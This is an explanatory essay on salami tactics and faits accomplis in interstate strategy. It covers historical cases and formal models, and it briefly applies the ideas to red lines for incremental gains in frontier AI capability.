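# Small steps toward dangerous AI: salami tactics, faits accomplis and unanswered capability gains

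## What salami tactics and faits accomplis are

Salami tactics are repeated small moves that gain ground against a rival, each too limited to provoke major retaliation. The name compares the method to eating a sausage in thin slices. Writers on politics and strategy have applied the term to the Communist takeover of Hungary after the Second World War, the American acquisition of Florida from Spain, and China's building work in the South China Sea. Each slice is usually a *fait accompli* (French for "accomplished fact"), a change that one side imposes without the other's consent, so that the other must either accept it or take on the burden of reversing it.

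Progress in artificial intelligence raises a similar problem. Suppose some level of capability would be dangerous, and developers approach it through a long series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last. At which model would anyone object? The question matters to governments that might threaten to stop a rival's AI project, and to companies that have promised extra safeguards once their models reach a stated level of capability.

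*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A *danger point* is the level of AI capability beyond which people may lose control of the systems, or one state may come to dominate the others. Nobody knows where it lies, and the danger may increase gradually, with no clear threshold. A *red line* is a limit that somebody states in advance, with the understanding that crossing it will bring a response. A government or company can set a red line at any level, even one far from the danger point.

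### Origin of the term

The phrase "salami tactics" comes from Hungarian politics. In the election of November 1945, the Hungarian Communist Party took 17 per cent of the vote and the Smallholders' Party, which drew most of the peasantry, took 56 per cent. By February 1952 the Communists were securely in power, and their leader, Mátyás Rákosi, told a party training course how they had got there. Rakosi (1952), in *How we took over Hungary*, recalled that the party gauged likely reactions before it demanded anything and started with modest demands wherever possible, "preventing the enemy from joining and mobilising forces against us". It then asked for more. With the banks, it first asked for government control and later for nationalisation of the largest. In industry, it asked for the mines, then for the big machine factories and the foundries. Taking over the whole of industry took four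 or five phases over several years.

In the English text of the address, the salami is only the Smallholders' Party. In March 1946 a bloc of left-wing parties gathered more than 40,000 demonstrators in Budapest, and the Smallholders gave way and expelled 21 of their deputies. More expulsions followed. That winter the Communists announced they had uncovered a conspiracy, some of the expelled members went to prison, and the Smallholder prime minister, on holiday in Switzerland, resigned and stayed there. Reporting on Rákosi's article in April 1952, TIME printed a version in which the phrase covers the entire programme, "demanding a little more each day, like cutting up a salami", and this wider sense became the common one.

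Rákosi did not use salami tactics for everything. He wanted full control of the secret police, and the party held it from the first day and refused to share posts there with its coalition partners. He also admitted, in TIME's version, that no open armed revolt was possible while Soviet troops were in the country. His opponents therefore had reasons not to fight besides the small size of each step, and it is hard to say how much of his success came from taking small steps.

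Some historians doubt that there was a method. Mazower (1998), in *Did Salami Tactics Really Happen?*, an extract from his book *Dark Continent*, treats the idea as a rationalisation that commentators later imposed on muddled, ad hoc and opportunistic events. Rákosi's speech cannot settle the matter, since he had won and had every reason to present luck as strategy. But Hungarians had noticed the slicing almost five years before he boasted of it. Popik, in *Salami Tactics*, an entry on the history of the phrase, reproduces an *Oxford English Dictionary* quotation from June 1947 that reports talk in Budapest that Rákosi "has eaten the last of the salami". According to the same account, Hungarians by then also considered the Smallholders' Party wrecked.

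### Schelling's child at the water's edge

The economist Thomas Schelling made the idea part of Cold War strategic theory in *Arms and Influence* (1966). The book's second chapter, "The Art of Commitment", proposes that a child must have invented salami tactics. A child who is told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his bare feet submerged, so he is not yet "in". If his parent allows that, he stands up, with no more of him in the water than before. Next he wades without going any deeper. Then he goes a little deeper and argues that, since he moves back and forth, it all averages out. Before long the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight.

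The child can always justify his next step because he compares it only with the last one, so he never has to explain how swimming fits the original instruction.

Schelling argued that the same tactics can work on governments because their commitments are vague at the edges, sometimes on purpose but more often because nobody could define them in full detail. No country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over the border. He wrote that there is "some threshold below which the commitment is just not operative", and that the threshold itself is usually unclear. A challenger can test for it by stopping a convoy or flying over a border. If he meets resistance, he says that it was an accident or that somebody acted without orders. If he meets none, he continues, enlarges the operation, and soon has a precedent. Where there is no clear line between a minor trespass and a major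 affront, he can start well below the threshold and increase the pressure gradually, so that no single step provokes a response.

Schelling saw the same property in other kinds of slow pressure. He observed that landlords rarely throw tenants out by force and instead turn off the water and electricity and wait. A blockade does little harm on the first day and not much more on the second, so the blockading power never reaches a well-defined moment when it might lose its nerve.

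He thought the method was risky for whoever used it. The Soviet Union kept adding to its position in Cuba for a long time, apparently without seeing that the United States would tolerate only so much. He suggested that the Korean War may have begun as a probe that its planners hoped would stay below the threshold for an American response. Uncertainty about the threshold can therefore deter as well as tempt. A defender known to react sometimes when it doesn't have to makes the gaps in its commitments less inviting, much as an occasional, randomly placed booby trap can partly substitute for a reliable tripwire.

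### Brute force, coercion and the fait accompli

Schelling was describing a sequence of moves, while the political scientist Dan Altman has done the most to isolate the single move. He explains it with a robbery in a set of briefing slides, *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman 2018). A criminal with a gun meets a wealthy man who is holding his wallet. If the criminal shoots the man and takes the wallet, that is *brute force*. If he demands the wallet and threatens to shoot, and the man hands it over, that is *coercion*. If he grabs the wallet and bets that the man will not attack him to get it back, that is a *fait accompli*. Altman's territorial examples are Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 for brute force, Germany's acquisition of the Sudetenland in 1938 for coercion, and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 for the fait accompli.

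Brute force, coercion and faits accomplis differ in when the victim's choice matters. Under brute force it hardly matters at all. Schelling pointed out in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, that a country with enough military strength may not need to bargain, because it can take some of the things it wants and has only the other side's strength and skill to overcome. Coercion needs the victim's cooperation before the coercer gains anything, so the threat has to be believable. In a fait accompli the victim chooses only after the loss. Altman notes that the taker can therefore make the gain without credibility, although credibility helps him keep it. He wants to avoid a fight but has done nothing to disable the other side, so he has to limit his aims and guess correctly how much loss the other side will accept.

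Schelling used "coercion" more broadly than Altman does, to include both deterrence, which keeps an adversary from starting something, and what he called *compellence*, which makes an adversary do something. The coercion in Altman's robbery example is compellence. Schelling thought compellence was harder than deterrence. To deter, a state digs in and waits, and the opponent decides whether to collide. To compel, it must move first, set a deadline, because without one "tomorrow never comes", and make clear how much it wants.

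A fait accompli is attractive because it swaps the roles. The defender, who only had to deter the grab, now has to compel the taker to leave, while the taker holds the new position and only has to deter. An essay in War on the Rocks quotes Young's *Politics of Force*, which calls the fait accompli "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate", unless the opponent would rather stand down. The same essay warns against separating faits accomplis too sharply from coercion, since a fait accompli can come with a threat that makes it coercive as well, though the taker often deliberately avoids making one.

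"Limited" is also relative. According to an Army War College discussion of faits accomplis, Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and nearly all of its navy in Crimea, with a single Ukrainian casualty. That loss was enormous by most measures, but it was limited in the sense used here because Ukraine and its supporters did not go to war to reverse it.

### How common the fait accompli is

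In his doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) argued against the established view that states win crises by signalling resolve and making credible threats. He described a crisis as a contest between a challenger who tries to make gains unilaterally and an adversary who tries to prevent them. He then tallied the ways states had acquired territory.

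The results appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* in December 2017, and Zachary Keck quotes the main figures in The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). Between 1918 and 2016, states seized territory by fait accompli 112 times, while only 13 publicly declared threats led a state to cede territory. From 1945 onward, the published figures are 82 seizures and 2 successful threats.

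Faits accomplis do not seem to have become more frequent, although Keck reads these numbers as a sign that they are on the rise. Subtracting the cases since 1945 leaves 30 land grabs and 11 coerced cessions for 1918 to 1944, so land grabs ran at slightly more than one a year both before and after 1945. Territorial gains by open threat, however, almost disappeared after 1945.

Altman's 112 land grabs include 28 immediate attempts by the target to retake the land, so they contain 84 distinct cases. He leaves out conquests of whole states, such as Kuwait. His tally of coercion covers publicly declared threats, so it may miss land that changed hands under quiet pressure. The Army War College discussion credits him with 65 cases since 1945, well below 82, and the two figures can't be reconciled without the coding rules behind each. None of these issues comes near to closing a gap of nine to one,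 let alone forty to one.

There were 28 attempts at recapture across 84 distinct seizures, so targets immediately tried to reverse roughly one seizure in three. They seem to have been more passive over islands. Altman's 2018 slides list 36 island seizures since 1918, 28 of them distinct. Only one, Argentina's 1982 landing in the Falklands, led to war. The Argentine government had wrongly expected Britain to accept the loss. No third country fired a shot for the victim in any of the island cases.

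Altman has since extended the work in a book, *Taking Territory*, which draws on 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's publication notice, *Dan Altman* (2026). The 175 are attempts, so the figure is not simply an update of the 112. The main finding is that methods have changed. Before 1945, challengers often started a war and then set out to occupy large territories; today they more often seize a small region and then try to avoid a war. They do not always succeed, and Altman traces many of the wars since 1945 to miscalculated faits accomplis. He also finds that the motives are often a matter of image, domestic politics or the ambitions of military officers, so a small grab may not be part of a larger plan.

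### When a series of small gains counts as salami tactics

A thief who snatches one wallet has carried out a fait accompli, but not salami tactics. In *Salami Tactics*, Maass (2021) complained that scholars had mostly used the term "salami tactics" on a "you know it when you see it" basis, and he set out four features that distinguish it. His main historical case, the American acquisition of Florida, includes an example of each.

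The parties must be *rivals* in sustained competition, each treating the other's gain as its own loss. Otherwise a minor move has no wider significance. Maass therefore excludes isolated episodes such as Armenia's pursuit of Nagorno-Karabakh and China's recovery of Hong Kong. Spain and the United States qualify easily, since both wanted regional power in North America and the land between the Appalachians and the Mississippi.

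The moves in salami tactics must be *faits accomplis*, deliberate changes made without the rival's prior consent. A state can make such a change by occupying land, widening a patrol route or building fortifications. In 1810 President James Madison sent an agent to encourage rebellion in West Florida. Rebels seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge in September, and a month later Madison announced that the United States was annexing the district, which left Spain to decide whether to start a war.

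Each move must have *limited scope*, inflicting a loss that the rival resents but that isn't worth fighting to recover. Spain had just been through years of civil war at home, and its American empire was coming apart, so a war over a few poorly defended forts would have put far more at risk than the forts were worth. Maass builds a formal model of this calculation. The rival has to see the loss as small, and a taker who underestimates how much the rival values the target provokes the retaliation he was trying to avoid.

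The last element is the *prospect of repetition*. A band of irregulars under another of Madison's agents seized Amelia Island, and Madison disavowed them while telling the governor of Georgia not to make them hand it back. American forces then took Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson captured every remaining Spanish fort except St. Augustine, and the following year Spain signed a treaty giving up the territory. Maass says the prospect of repetition is enough, because salami tactics are a policy regardless of the outcome. A state that stops after one failed slice was still using them if it had more slices in mind.

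An actor can therefore use salami tactics without a master plan. Maass thinks that the fall of Ukraine's president in 2014 took Vladimir Putin by surprise, and that he seized Crimea to salvage what he could. On that view, the muddle and opportunism that Mazower found in Eastern Europe would not disqualify the Hungarian case. Maass's definition does require someone who takes deliberately and a rival who loses something with each slice, so it excludes a build-up that nobody directs against a rival, however small the increments.

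### Brinkmanship and the grey zone

People sometimes confuse salami tactics with *brinkmanship*, which means deliberately raising a risk that both sides share until one backs down. In Schelling's example, two cars are on a collision course, and one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, so only the other can prevent the crash. The first driver needs his opponent to see the danger and fear it, whereas someone using salami tactics wants each move to look too trivial for anyone to take a risk over.

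*Grey-zone conflict* is a looser idea. Maass quotes a definition of it as revisionism by unconventional means in "the ambiguous no-man's-land between peace and war", and he agrees with critics that the category is too broad to give policymakers much precise guidance. The term describes the means a state uses, while salami tactics describe how its gains add up, so one operation can be both. Russia used a grey-zone method to achieve a fait accompli when its soldiers, in unmarked uniforms, took over Crimea's parliament, airports and military bases.

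## Why a rival lets each small step pass

Under Maass's definition, each move in salami tactics has to be small enough that the rival would rather accept the loss than fight over it. In an appendix to *Salami Tactics*, he works out how small that is, using a game between a state that may take something and a rival that may respond.

The state moves first, and either leaves things as they are or launches a fait accompli. If it launches one, the rival either accepts the change or retaliates, by force or by other means such as sanctions.

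| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Q_S, Q_R | what the existing situation is worth to the state and to the rival |
| c | what the step costs the state to carry out |
| i | the influence that passes from the rival to the state |
| x_S | the further gains the state expects to follow |
| x_R | the further losses the rival expects to follow |
| r | what it costs the rival to retaliate |
| v | the probability that retaliation reverses the step |
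| u | the punishment that retaliation inflicts on the state |
| p | the probability that the rival accepts |

A rival that accepts the step ends up with Q_R − i − x_R. A rival that retaliates pays r for certain. With probability 1 − v the retaliation fails, and then it suffers the present and future losses anyway, so on average it ends up with Q_R − r − (1 − v)(i + x_R). Q_R cancels when the rival compares the two, and it accepts if

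r > v(i + x_R).

The rival accepts a step when retaliating would do it more harm than it can expect retaliation to prevent. What it lost in earlier steps does not affect this comparison.

The state launches the step if the gains it expects to keep exceed its costs, including any punishment:

(1 − v(1 − p))(i + x_S) > c + (1 − p)u.

If the rival is certain to accept, p is 1 and the condition becomes i + x_S > c. A state that wants its step to go unopposed therefore needs one large enough to outweigh its cost but small enough for the rival to accept, so i must lie between c − x_S and r/v − x_R. Maass combines the two limits into r > v(c + x_R − x_S), and such a step exists whenever this inequality holds.

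From this he derives five conditions that favour salami tactics. The rival would lose a lot by retaliating (high r), the step is hard to reverse (low v), and the state gives up little to take it (low c). The rival also has little fear of what comes next (low x_R), so it tolerates a larger step, and the state expects further gains (high x_S), so even a tiny step is worth taking.

### The five conditions in Florida

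The American annexation of Florida met all five. Spain had much to lose by retaliating because its empire was crumbling, and the Americans exploited this. In December 1818, after rebel victories in Buenos Aires, New Granada, Venezuela and Chile, Secretary of State John Quincy Adams startled the Spanish negotiator, Luis de Onís, by threatening to recognise the Latin American republics. Two months earlier, Britain had secured an agreement among the European powers to deny Spain military aid.

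The steps required little of the United States. Even in Jackson's campaign of 1818, the most demanding of them, the garrisons at St. Marks and Pensacola surrendered without a fight. Spain then had little hope of reversing the steps, and Adams warned Onís that without a quick agreement "Spain would not have the possession of Florida to give us".

American leaders also tried to calm Spanish fears, as Madison did with his disavowals. His successor, James Monroe, rebuked Jackson firmly enough to convince Onís that the general had acted on his own. In the talks, Spain most wanted a firm border with its Mexican territory, and the treaty of 1819 drew one all the way to the Pacific. Six years later Adams, by then president, told his minister to Mexico to raise the idea of moving that border.

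Spanish leaders saw through much of this and called American conduct "Machiavellian", but they signed anyway. Spain's weakness seems to have mattered more than American reassurance. Maass chose Florida because it matched the situation his model describes, and he did not study cases in which states held back. The episode therefore shows how his conditions work, but not whether they predict when states will use salami tactics.

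### Acting in the face of punishment

A state may also go ahead when it expects the rival to retaliate. With p at 0, the condition for launching becomes (1 − v)(i + x_S) > c + u. This can hold even when u is high if v is low, because the rival can then hurt the state without getting back what it lost.

According to Maass, the United States responded to Russia's 2008 war in Georgia with little more than humanitarian aid and an airlift that brought a Georgian brigade home from Iraq, but annexing Crimea in 2014 made sanctions close to certain. He argues that Putin accepted them because annexation secured the naval base at Sevastopol, obstructed Ukraine's path into NATO and was popular at home, and because nobody was likely to take the peninsula back. Russia's prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, estimated by the end of 2015 that sanctions had cost the country more than $100 billion. Maass thinks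 Putin expected them to cost less, since oil prices had not yet fallen when Russia annexed Crimea.

The Western side of this case fits the acceptance rule less well. If v was close to zero, so was v(i + x_R), and a rival following the rule should have done nothing. Governments imposed sanctions anyway, presumably hoping to discourage the next step even if they could not undo the last one. Maass's formula uses the single number v for both effects, because a successful reversal also prevents all the future losses.

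### A stake of 20 in ten steps

Suppose a rival holds something worth 20 to it, and another state takes it in ten steps worth 2 each. If the rival retaliates, it loses 6 and has a 0.8 chance of reversing the current step and ending the series. It cannot recover what it lost in earlier steps.

A rival that looks only at the current step sets x_R at zero. Since 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 is less than 6, it accepts the step. It makes the same comparison at all ten steps and loses the whole 20. A rival that foresees the whole sequence adds the 18 still to come to the present loss of 2. Since 0.8 × 20 = 16 is more than 6, it resists at the first step.

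| Steps already lost | Still at stake | 0.8 × what is still at stake | Far-sighted rival (r = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 16 | resists |
| 3 | 14 | 11.2 | resists |
| 6 | 8 | 6.4 | resists |
| 7 | 6 | 4.8 | accepts |
| 9 | 2 | 1.6 | accepts |

Once seven steps are gone, even a rival with foresight does better to let the rest pass. It may regret losing the first seven, but only 6 remains at stake, and a 0.8 chance of saving that is worth 4.8, less than the 6 it would have to sacrifice to resist. Spain was in much the same position by the end of 1818.

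A state that wants all ten slices therefore has to take the first seven without a fight, which is possible if the rival underestimates what is coming. Suppose the rival thinks that either all the remaining slices will follow or none will. It resists the first step only if it puts the chance of the whole series above 31 per cent. That threshold rises to 46 per cent at the fourth step and 92 per cent at the seventh. Each step gives the rival more reason to suspect a campaign, but it also leaves less to save, so the rival needs to be surer before it acts.

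Discounting has a similar effect. If the rival counts each later loss at 70 per cent of the one before it, the ten losses add up to about 6.5 instead of 20. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 5.2, so the rival accepts the first step even though it expects all ten.

Several rivals may also fail to act together. If three states share the loss equally, each stands to lose 6.7, and a 0.8 chance of preventing that loss is worth 5.3 to each. None of them will give up 6 to resist alone, although resisting would be worth 16 to the three together.

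Maass's rival also has to choose once and for all, whereas a real government can let a step pass and see whether another follows. Suppose a rival puts the chance of the whole series at 70 per cent. Resisting now is better for it than giving up for good, but waiting one step is better still. By waiting, it loses a 0.8 chance of saving 2, worth 1.6, but gains a 30 per cent chance of never having to spend the 6, worth 1.8. If a second step comes and the rival again persuades itself that this may be the last, it waits again, and it can go on waiting until resistance is no longer worthwhile.

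A response that lowers r avoids all these problems. If r falls from 6 to 1.5, even the rival that sees only the current step resists it, since 1.6 is more than 1.5. Maass therefore urges governments facing salami tactics to prepare limited responses, such as sanctions, cyber operations or a fait accompli of their own elsewhere. He also recommends fortifying likely targets in advance, which makes a step harder to carry out and leaves the attacker to decide whether to escalate.

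### Rivals who see the whole series coming

In the example, the slices have a fixed size. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) let the taker choose the size and found that salami tactics can work against a rival that foresees everything.

In his model, two states share a territory. In each period one of them, the taker, sets a new division, and the other, the defender, accepts it or fights a war that eliminates one of the two. The chance of winning depends on how much land each side held in the previous period, so land taken in one period makes the taker stronger in the next. Both sides know this, and they know the taker will try to take more later.

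In the simplest version a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land. Call the taker's share x, the next slice s, and the defender's cost of war k, and let each side value the next period at a fraction δ of the present one. If the defender fights now, it can expect (1 − x)/(1 − δ) − k. If it gives up the slice and fights next period, it can expect (1 − x − s)/(1 − δ) − δk, which reflects less land to fight for and a war whose cost comes later. These are equal when

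s = k(1 − δ)².

The taker demands that much every period until the defender has no land left. If holding all the land for one period is worth 1, k is 2 and δ is 0.9, the slice is 2 per cent of the territory. A defender that starts with half the land loses it all in 25 periods, and fighting is never the better choice in any of them. Because it can always fight next period on almost the same terms, a defender that would rather suffer the damage from fighting later than now has enough reason to wait.

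Foresight helps the defender only by making the slices thinner. If land had no effect on military power, the taker in this example would take 20 per cent once and then stop. Because land does affect power, the defender guards it more closely, and the taker gets only 2 per cent at a time but takes another slice each period. With greater patience (δ = 0.99), the slice shrinks to 0.02 per cent and the same defender lasts 2,500 periods. Fearon concludes that no state can credibly threaten war "over a small enough piece of salami".

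The defender does not always lose everything. If a little extra land adds only slightly to a state's chance of winning, the slicing stops at a roughly equal division. If it adds a great deal, the larger state gradually absorbs the smaller one, and a taker that starts out much weaker has to appease the defender with slices of its own land.

War breaks out in Fearon's model when the taker can't make its steps small enough. The stake may be divisible only into large pieces, or a small piece of ground, such as a river crossing or the Golan Heights, might bring a sudden jump in military power. A dissatisfied taker would like to promise not to exploit that jump, but it has every incentive to break the promise once it holds the ground. The defender knows this and may prefer to fight while it still holds the ground itself. Powell (2006) argued that the same mechanism operates in preventive war and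 in attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first.

A rival can thus lose a little at a time without being deceived about anything, so long as it discounts the future and each loss is small enough. Maass objects that such models assume both sides discount the future equally. He cites Thomas Chadefaux, who showed that the peaceful outcome can break down between states that discount the future at different rates.

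Deception matters more when the rival does not know what the other side wants. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, used Britain in the 1930s as his example. A declining state faces a rising one whose aims may be limited or unlimited. The declining state would rather make concessions if those aims are limited, but would rather fight, and fight soon, if they are unlimited, because it is getting weaker. It could learn more about the other side's aims by waiting, but it would be weaker by the time it knew. In the ten-step example, suppose that decline has cut the rival's chance of reversing a step from 0.8 to 0.4 by the time three steps are gone. The rival then compares 0.4 × 14 = 5.6 with 6 and accepts, four steps earlier than it would have at full strength.

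A rising state can start seizing territory before it catches up with its rival. Hastey (2020), in *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, built a model in which any shift in power can set off a fait accompli if the losses from the grab are small enough. He used it to explain why China seized positions in the South China Sea but held back in the East China Sea. He also found that preventive war becomes worthwhile more easily than earlier models had suggested, so in his account the same shift in power can lead to small grabs or large wars.

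According to Maass, the political scientist Ahmer Tarar gave two reasons why a state might grab something instead of bargaining for it, in a 2016 article on the military fait accompli. One is poor information. When neither side is sure what the other would fight for, taking a limited piece gives a state an alternative to starting a war or accepting an ultimatum. The other is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot rely on its rival to keep a bargain and so prefers to take what it wants directly. Tarar's model does not allow for repeated grabs or for responses short of war, so it explains a single grab better than a series of them.

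### Unequal stakes, several rivals and unknown costs

In Maass's model, whatever influence the state gains, the rival loses. Maass notes that in practice the two sides may value the same slice differently, so the rival may surprise the state. Suppose one of the ten slices contains a place that the rival values at 10 instead of 2. The rival's chance of saving that slice alone is then worth 8, and even the short-sighted rival fights for it, as Britain fought for the Falklands.

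A step can also benefit the rival. If the rival loses 2 in influence and gains 1 in trade with each step, the far-sighted rival has a net 10 at stake instead of 20, and resistance is worthwhile only during the first three steps instead of the first seven.

The model also has only one rival and one taker. A government that faces several possible takers might resist one of them over a trivial slice to discourage the others. Strategists often treat this as a decisive argument against concessions, but Treisman (2004) argues that the presumption against appeasement is far too strong.

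The taker rarely knows how much the rival would lose by retaliating. Suppose it knows only that this loss, r, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12. A rival that considers each step on its own resists if r is below 1.6, a 13 per cent chance. If r never changes, a taker that gets away with one step knows the other nine are safe. But r may well change, as governments fall or a crisis elsewhere ends. If it varies independently from step to step, the chance of getting through all ten is only 24 per cent, because the rival has ten chances to find a moment when it would lose little by resisting.

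In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) used a simple bargaining game and found that raising the cost of conflict can make conflict more or less likely, depending on how high the cost already is. They also found that a state that expands its territory today may increase the risk of conflict later.

### When nearly all the loss comes at one unknown step

The ten-step example assumes that the losses grow evenly. Some losses grow unevenly, as the loss from advancing AI would if there were a sharp danger point. Suppose that the rival loses 0.2 from each of nine steps and 18.2 from the other, so that the total is still 20, and that the large loss is equally likely to come at any of the ten steps.

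The rival's choice is easy if it knows which step would bring the large loss. If it is the eighth, the rival can let the first seven pass, losing 1.4 in total, and resist the eighth, much as Fearon's defender fights before giving up the riverbank.

If the rival doesn't know which step is the costly one, the first step still costs 2 on average, so the short-sighted rival accepts it and the far-sighted one resists, as before. After seven harmless steps, the costly one must be among the last three. The rival still has 18.6 at stake, and resisting is worth 14.9, compared with only 4.8 when losses were even. The far-sighted rival therefore has good reason to resist until the costly step and almost none after it. The short-sighted rival accepts the first eight steps. If the costly step hasn't come by then, there is an even chance that it is next, and the rival resists. But there was an 80 per cent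 chance that it would come in the first eight steps.

The harmful step may also make the taker too strong to dislodge. If it cuts v to 0.2, the rival would gain 3.6 by retaliating afterwards but lose 6, so it accepts the loss from this step too. It can then protect itself only by resisting before the harmful step, when every step it has seen has been harmless.

Harmless steps also reassure the rival. Suppose it thinks at first that there is an even chance that one of the steps is harmful. Resisting the first step is then worth 8.8 to it, more than the 6 it would lose by resisting. Each harmless step reasonably makes it a little more confident that there is nothing to fear. After five of them, the value of resisting has dropped to 5.6, so the rival accepts the sixth, even though there is still a one in three chance that the harmful step lies ahead.

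## How red lines are evaded, and when small steps are resisted

A rival that judges each step only when it comes can find a reason to accept nearly all of them. It can try to avoid this by deciding in advance where it will resist and announcing that point as a red line. The challenger then has to gain ground without crossing the line.

Altman's theory of crises is built on a contest in which states search each other's red lines for weaknesses and take as much as they can without openly firing on the other side. The weaknesses are essentially grey areas, where a move gains something and nobody can say for certain that it breaks the rule. *Advancing without Attacking* (Altman 2018) adds that states also use these weaknesses to put pressure on an opponent.

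In his thesis, he tested the theory on the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The two crises include red lines that were incomplete, arbitrary, hard to verify and imprecise.

### Berlin, 1948–49

A red line is *incomplete* if it rules out one route to an outcome and leaves another open. After the Second World War the United States, Britain and France each occupied a sector of Berlin, about 100 miles inside the Soviet zone of Germany. An attack on their troops there would have meant war, but the Soviets could also push them out by cutting off the city's supplies. No formal agreement guaranteed Western access by road or rail, although the occupying powers had agreed in writing on three air corridors.

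A line is *arbitrary* if it is no more natural a place to stop than the points on either side of it. According to the Fandom wiki article *Berlin blockade*, the Soviets allowed Western cargo on a single railway line, limited to ten trains a day. Nobody would have gone to war over a cut from ten trains to nine, or from nine to eight.

In the spring of 1948 the Soviets gradually tightened their hold on access to Berlin. In an account published by ADST, an American archive of diplomatic oral history, an eyewitness recalled that the trains stopped because a bridge over the Elbe supposedly needed repair, while the autobahn stayed open. In June the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones and then in West Berlin, which the Soviets saw as a fait accompli against them. According to the University of Birmingham's *Cold War History*, the electricity supply from the Soviet sector to the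 western sectors stopped just before midnight on 23 June, and the next day the Soviet authorities reported "technical difficulties" on every road, railway and waterway into the city.

General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, urged Washington to send an armed convoy. President Truman and his secretary of state, George Marshall, chose a less risky course, which Marshall called "firm" but "unprovocative", as a Dickinson College course page recounts. The Soviets could have stopped a convoy just by blocking the road, leaving the Americans to fire first or turn back.

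The airlift put the Soviets in that position instead. They could close the land routes without violence, but American Heritage's *The Airlift Begins* points out that they could not interfere with the aircraft without starting a war. Soviet pilots harassed the transports but did not shoot them down. Western aircraft delivered about 2.3 million tons of supplies, and the Soviets reopened the land routes in May 1949.

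### Cuba, 1962

On 4 September 1962 President John F. Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union placed organised combat forces or offensive ground-to-ground missiles, among other things, in Cuba. That line was *hard to verify*. According to the chronology in Slantchev (2004), American intelligence concluded that month that there were no missiles in Cuba. But Soviet ships were landing them in September, and an American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had meant to reveal the missiles only once they were in place.

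The line was also *imprecise*, because the two sides could read the word "offensive" differently. Soviet officials said that everything they sent was for defence, and they could say this of the missiles too, because they wanted them partly to deter an American invasion. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the weapons that Kennedy called offensive, and the two governments then argued for about three weeks over whether these included Il-28 bombers.

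Kennedy had given himself a reason to defend the line by declaring it. On 16 October he told his advisers that perhaps he should have said a month earlier that the United States did not care about missiles in Cuba. Since he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger.

Even in this best-known case of a government resisting a step, Kennedy enforced only part of his warning. His September statement had ruled out Soviet combat forces as well as missiles, but about 41,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, far more than Washington believed. Most of them eventually left, but more because Moscow had fallen out with Havana than because of American threats.

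Altman's theory explains the start of this crisis better than its end. Kofman (2020), in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy*, classifies Cuba as a fait accompli for strategic position, a gamble he says the militarily weaker side often takes. Kennedy's naval quarantine fits the theory too, because it left the Soviets to decide whether to force a confrontation at sea. But the crisis ended through ordinary coercion and bargaining, with Khrushchev removing the missiles after the United States had threatened to attack and secretly promised to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey.

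### Grey areas on the map

Altman also looked for grey areas in all the land grabs since 1918. He counted two geographical kinds, islands lying awkwardly between two countries' core territories and borders whose exact position is ambiguous. Two-thirds of the grabs targeted one or the other, though such places make up a small part of the world's land, so states seem to seek them out. Altman concludes that states attempt more faits accomplis in grey areas because it is easier to gain territory there without provoking a war.

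An ambiguous border may also give a state a grievance, and a state with a grievance might seize the land even if the border were clear. Kofman observes that faits accomplis cluster around long-running disputes over neighbouring territory, and that respect for sovereignty does not restrain states that think the land is rightfully theirs. The two-thirds figure is therefore stronger evidence of where land grabs happen than of what causes them.

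Altman and Miller applied the theory to nuclear programmes. A government that wants to stop a rival from getting nuclear weapons might draw its red line at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one, and each line has different weaknesses that the rival can exploit. Anyone proposing a red line for AI has to make a similar choice.

### How often targets fight back

Targets often respond to small steps. In Altman's data, they immediately tried to reverse about one seizure in three. Resistance was much more common in another count of territorial faits accomplis, where targets showed restraint in only about a third of cases and most attempts at reversal succeeded. The two counts probably include different cases and define attempts at reversal differently.

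Close studies of four cases, from the South China Sea to the Falklands, suggest that targets hold back only if the lost territory is not vital to them and they expect restraint to bring a better overall settlement or help them deal with a more pressing threat. This agrees with Maass's rule for when a rival accepts a step.

The same cases suggest that attempts at reversal succeed when the taker has underestimated the target's resolve and overestimated its own support abroad. Maass's model leaves this out by giving retaliation a fixed chance of success. A real taker decides whether to fight for what it has seized, and it has little reason to fight hard if it chose the target because it looked easy to take. If a slice is worth 2 to the taker and defending it against a determined rival would mean losses of 3, the taker does better to hand it back, unless it expects many more slices to follow.

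The success rate may make resistance look easier than it is, since targets presumably resist when they expect to succeed. Those that did not resist might have failed if they had tried.

### The Falklands, Kargil and Zhenbao

The Falklands looked like a safe target for Argentina. About 1,800 people lived there, 8,000 miles from Britain, and the British government planned to withdraw the navy's ice patrol ship from the region. In 1976 Argentina had quietly set up a base on Southern Thule, an uninhabited British island far to the south-east, and Britain had done little except protest. The troops who landed in the Falklands on 2 April 1982 had orders to avoid killing British soldiers, and they killed none. Britain sent a fleet anyway, and the Argentine forces on the islands surrendered on 14 June, after about 900 people had died. Kofman remarks that Argentina did not expect the British navy to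 come, and that arguably the navy did not expect to either. No other island seizure on Altman's list led to war.

Altman noted in 2018 that the other two fights, at Zhenbao in 1969 and at Kargil in 1999, were the only times nuclear powers had fought each other.

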